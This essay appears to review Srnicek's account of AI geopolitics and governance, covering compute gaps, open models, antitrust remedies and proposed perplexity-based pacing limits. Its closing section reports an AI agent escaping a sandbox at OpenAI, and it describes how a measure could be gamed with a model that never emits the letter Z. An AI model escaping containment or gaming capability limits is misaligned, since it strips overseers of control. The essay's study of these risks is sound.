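So far the gap between American and Chinese models has not grown steadily. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, recorded in the summer of 2026, the China analyst Jordan Schneider says that Chinese models were about 18 months behind when ChatGPT came out, and that the gap later fell to nine months, rose to twelve and fell again to about six. This is evidence that the American lead was not yet compounding by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, partly because a company's best model isn't always public. Anthropic, for instance, released its Mythos model only gradually and could use it for research in the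 meantime.

Schneider thinks compute matters more than the gap between the best models. He estimates that the rest of the world has ten to twelve times as much compute as China, and serving a model to large numbers of users takes far more compute than training it. This complicates Srnicek's argument that China concentrates on diffusion because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier. If Schneider is right, the chip shortage hinders diffusion even more than it hinders competition at the frontier.

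Open-weight models offer a partial way round it. An American cloud company can run Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for customers anywhere without needing Chinese chips. But the cloud company then collects the rent, and the productivity gains go to whichever economies use the model. This can take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic without doing much for Chinese industry. A low price per unit of text also doesn't always make a model cheaper to use, since a weaker model may need more text to finish a task.

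Evidence on how widely companies use AI is thinner. By late 2025, fewer than one in ten American companies were using it to produce goods or services, and use among large firms was falling, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Phenomenal World. The survey predates the 2026 jump in AI companies' revenue. In China, many new data centres were underused in 2025 and officials worried about a glut of AI products, though demand for compute had picked up by late 2026. Srnicek points out that OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, became popular among Chinese grandmothers while remaining niche in the United States. Such enthusiasm may help, but it is weak evidence that factories have reorganised their work.

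Ding has been more doubtful about China than Srnicek is, arguing that the country is worse at spreading technologies than its record of invention would suggest. The two strategies also differ less than they seem to, because the American export order of 2025 is a plan to get other countries to adopt American AI. However, the US government now requires licences to export the necessary chips to several large markets.

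### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The alliance between the state and technology companies can break down even where it should be most secure, with companies that already work with the military. This happened with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to security. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a federal court in California had sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation.

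Anthropic is a frontier start-up with a commercial interest in staying ahead of China, yet it fell out with the government over how the military could use its product. The dispute doesn't fit neatly into Srnicek's factions, and it doesn't fit a simple story in which companies and the state have merged. A writer interviewed in Green European Journal's *Toppling the AI Empire* describes this case better by calling the relationship between Washington and Silicon Valley "an alliance of convenience, but a very fraught one". That description is also compatible with Srnicek's more cautious passages, where he stresses that the largest companies remain fairly independent of the state.

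### Why Srnicek calls it an interregnum

Srnicek calls the years since the Silicon Valley Consensus broke down an interregnum, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for a crisis in which an old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born. He sees the beginnings of a new order in both countries, built on alliances between technology companies and the state's economic and security interests. He does not say that it has arrived, since some companies still want open markets and each faction has to keep winning over a government that can change its mind.

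American policy on chips has been unsettled. In less than two years, Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China, allowed them, offered China the better H200, and then tried to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

Srnicek thinks supply chains are too closely connected for the world to divide cleanly into an American and a Chinese half. According to Wray, he expects the two countries' technologies to overlap, with many governments trying to balance between them. Malaysia is already in a similar position, since most buyers there now depend on an American licence for advanced chips but can still download Chinese models.

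## What the argument means for AI governance

In *Silicon Empires*, Srnicek explains at length who is gaining control of AI, but he proposes little in response. In his review for Jacobin, Ben Wray finds only two demands in the book, that the United States and China should not go to war and that the largest technology companies should not dominate AI development. Wray considers these a useful start, but he thinks a socialist programme also has to explain what role AI should play in the economy, how to govern it and how it should relate to the state.

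Srnicek was bolder in *Inventing the Future* (2015), in which he and Alex Williams urged the left to embrace automation as part of a vision of life after capitalism. He told The Blockchain Socialist that he still hopes for a future with less work, provided that a better social system gives people what they need to live well.

In that interview he proposed two principles for the left. It should prevent power and wealth from becoming concentrated, and it should make sure that AI benefits workers or at least doesn't harm them. The concern for workers goes beyond the demands Wray found. Srnicek expects conflicts over surveillance in particular, and mentions a report that Meta was recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and eye movements. Such data could be used to train AI agents to replace those employees.

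Srnicek calls attempts to ban AI "political non-starters", because rival companies and rival countries would all have to agree. He doesn't expect protesters to stop data centres either, since a company that can't build in Maine will build in Texas. But protests give towns leverage to make a company guarantee that electricity prices won't rise, pay for a better grid, build renewable power and go without tax breaks. These are sensible terms, but a town could win all of them and still have no say over what the data centre is for, which leaves open Wray's question about who should govern AI.

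Srnicek wants to reduce the danger of war by sparing other countries from choosing a side. Governments and companies would contribute to a shared repository of open models and related software, and any country could use it to build its own systems. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian similarly imagines a digital version of the Non-Aligned Movement, the states that stayed out of both Cold War blocs. A repository would make countries less dependent on foreign models, but they would still need chips, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones.

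### Four remedies and the layers they change

A policy can weaken the companies in one layer of the AI stack without reducing their power in the others. Compulsory data sharing, for example, acts on the model layer, because developers train models on data. In 2020 the European Commission suggested forcing companies to share data in some circumstances, on fair terms. Srnicek warned in *Data, Compute, Labour* that opening up data could backfire by giving the technology giants more free data while everyone else trains on Amazon's servers.

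His objection is strong when anybody can use the data, since the company with the most compute will get the most out of it, but weaker when the data comes with conditions. *Dismantling AI capitalism* (Verdegem, 2022) discusses data trusts, which stand between the people who generate data and the organisations that want it, and allow its use only for agreed purposes. A trust for hospital records could license them to small developers and refuse Google. Such trusts might achieve more now than in 2020, because developers already have the text of the internet and compete for specialised data.

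Srnicek now favours data portability, which lets users take their data with them when they change services. An AI assistant with data on someone's health, work and travel plans can give better advice than a new one, so its user has a reason to stay. Portability would weaken that reason, mainly in the application layer, before AI companies gain the hold over users that social networks have. Srnicek also wants open technical standards, and he welcomed Anthropic's decision to give its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the non-profit Linux Foundation.

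Open-weight models put downward pressure on model prices. In the earlier example of the contract-checking application, this competition moved money from the model maker to the application maker, while the cloud company and the chip supplier earned as much as before. Open models pose little threat to infrastructure companies, because anyone who runs an advanced one for many users still needs a data centre.

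In 2020 Srnicek described open source as "a strategic tool for Big Tech" rather than an alternative to it. Companies build their own products on code that others wrote for free, and free toolkits like TensorFlow help them recruit. The best argument for openness is that, whatever a company's motive for releasing a model, people who have downloaded it can keep using it after the company raises its prices or a foreign government cuts off access. Srnicek makes much of this argument himself in the interview. But his repository needs a steady supply of good models, and Meta and Alibaba held back their newest ones in 2026, so governments might have to pay for the training.

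Merger control affects who owns the start-ups that make models and applications. According to figures Verdegem cites, Apple had bought 29 AI companies since 2010, Google 15, Microsoft 13, Facebook 12 and Amazon 7. Google's purchases included DeepMind, which now leads its AI research, so blocking that deal might have changed the industry. But merger control doesn't stop a company from building things itself, as Google did with its chips. It can also miss the investments and compute contracts that give large companies what Srnicek calls control without ownership, unless regulators have the power to review them too.

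Verdegem doubts that breaking up the largest companies would help, since a social network is valuable because it connects everyone. This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI, where users switch between models easily. A regulator could separate Google's cloud business from its models without cutting users off from each other, though Google would lose some of the savings from fitting its models to its own chips.

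Publicly owned compute would change the cloud layer, which the other remedies barely affect. Verdegem proposes it as part of an AI commons, meaning resources that people own and govern together. Governments would pool their money to build computing capacity and open it to universities, companies and civic groups. They would also fund universities well enough to keep their researchers. Communities and workers would help decide which work to automate. Verdegem's proposal is much closer to the programme Wray wants than Srnicek's two demands are.

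But public compute is expensive. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That would buy about four 200-megawatt campuses at Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $8.2 billion each. Much of the money would go to Nvidia or another chip supplier. Srnicek warns that Europe could spend $200 billion on a leading model and see a better one come out three months later. He thinks Europe hasn't decided whether to compete at the frontier or to get AI into wider use. Public compute looks more promising for wider use, because many hospitals and universities can do without the best model.

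Verdegem may also overestimate how many people would support a commons. Slobodian points out that more than half of Americans have a financial stake in the big technology companies, often through pension funds, so they gain from the profits that a commons would reduce.

### What companies gain from regulation

Political economists ask who would profit from a proposed rule. *The AI Matrix* (2026), another book in this tradition, treats grand stories about AI as "rhetorical ammunition" in fights over technology and wealth. Two disputes from late 2026 are good tests of this approach's limits.

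On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and improve their safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them, subscribers get less for their money.

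According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI will escape human control if profit-seeking companies set the safety rules through private, self-serving deals.

Srnicek's account gives a reason to be suspicious of an agreed slowdown. All four defendants make leading models, which cost more with each generation, and a slowdown would let each company earn money from its current model for longer. But it would also help companies outside the agreement, including Chinese ones, to catch up, and a frontier company's prices depend on its lead. On Srnicek's account, Anthropic therefore has motives both to support a slowdown and to oppose it.

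An AI company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so each keeps going even if all of them would rather slow down. Senior employees of several AI companies described this pressure in a July statement, which the plaintiffs now cite as early evidence of coordination. Economists know the same problem from price-fixing, where every shop would like all shops to charge more but loses customers if it raises prices alone. Unlike a cartel, which takes money from customers for its members, a real safety agreement protects the public, though it may leave customers worse off. Somebody outside the companies has to judge which kind of agreement this is, and Amodei had asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least make them possible.

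The other dispute is about how to measure AI progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that companies should use perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, its loss is the average of −log *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

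Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI can become relative to people, and to let companies loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

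Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. To show what perplexity misses, Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

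A cynic could explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions by self-interest even if the two companies had swapped them. As things stand, the cynic can say that OpenAI wants a limit that leaves its reinforcement learning alone, and that Anthropic resists a limit that might soon hold it back.

Whether these objections are right doesn't depend on what Anthropic stands to gain. It is more informative that people with no model to sell had already raised similar ones. Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that they worried companies would keep finding better training methods during a slowdown and leap ahead once it ended. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They add an objection of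 their own, that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party oversees it. Pachocki had himself conceded that perplexity doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining.

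OpenAI also gave up an advantage by publishing its scores, since competitors can now see more clearly where it stands. Pachocki acknowledges this, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for making a real sacrifice.

A proposal that serves its author can still be right, so knowing who would gain is mainly useful for deciding where to look for faults. OpenAI left out the inspector and the penalty, the parts that would constrain it most, so a regulator should start there. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI took a similarly balanced view of a policy paper that OpenAI published in April. Fortune (2026) quotes him praising its ideas on audits and incident reporting, but he also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in lobbying for policies that suit the industry.

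### Who owns AI, and whether anyone can control it

Many people who work on AI governance worry less about who owns advanced AI than about whether anyone can control it. A model's behaviour emerges from training, so developers can't simply find and correct a faulty line of code if the model pursues the wrong aims. Such a model, if sufficiently capable, would be dangerous whether it belonged to Google, a government or a cooperative, and researchers could train one in a public data centre too. On this view, it may help that so few organisations can build the most advanced models. Inspectors can watch five developers more closely than five hundred, and five can more easily agree to stop. Open-weight releases make control harder, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

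Srnicek gives this view less credit than it deserves. In the interview he says that fears of a superhuman AI taking over rest on assumptions that probably won't hold, but he doesn't say which ones. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The escape was far from a takeover, but it happened at a company with the expertise and the motive to prevent it.

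Srnicek's own approach is strongest on the problems that would remain even if AI could be controlled. A perfectly obedient AI would give enormous power to whoever gave it orders, so the public would still need protection from its owner. Ownership also helps explain why companies race. A company that owes tens of billions of dollars can't easily stop work to investigate a fault, and a government that relies on that company for cloud services and military software may not want to make it stop. Having only a few developers therefore makes supervision easier only if the supervisor can resist pressure from them.

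The two camps agree on a good deal. Srnicek considers AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons a serious threat to humanity, and he wants international supervision because he doesn't think the world should depend on Amodei's good will. Altman also worries about a few powerful companies controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. Both camps have reason to fear a race between the United States and China, which could make war more likely and a slowdown harder to agree on. But rival countries would have to agree to international supervision, the same obstacle that led Srnicek to dismiss bans.

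The two camps conflict most over open models, and Srnicek is torn himself. He wants a public repository of them, but he is alarmed by the idea of everyone having a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos on their phone, and he admits he has no easy answer. One compromise would be to release only models below a certain level of danger and keep the rest in a few closely supervised facilities. Several countries could own each facility together, much as Verdegem suggests for public compute, so even a few facilities could have many owners.

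Even so, restricting releases may only delay wider access to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. Srnicek put open models about six months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a regulator who discovers a dangerous capability in a new closed model has about six months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same capability.
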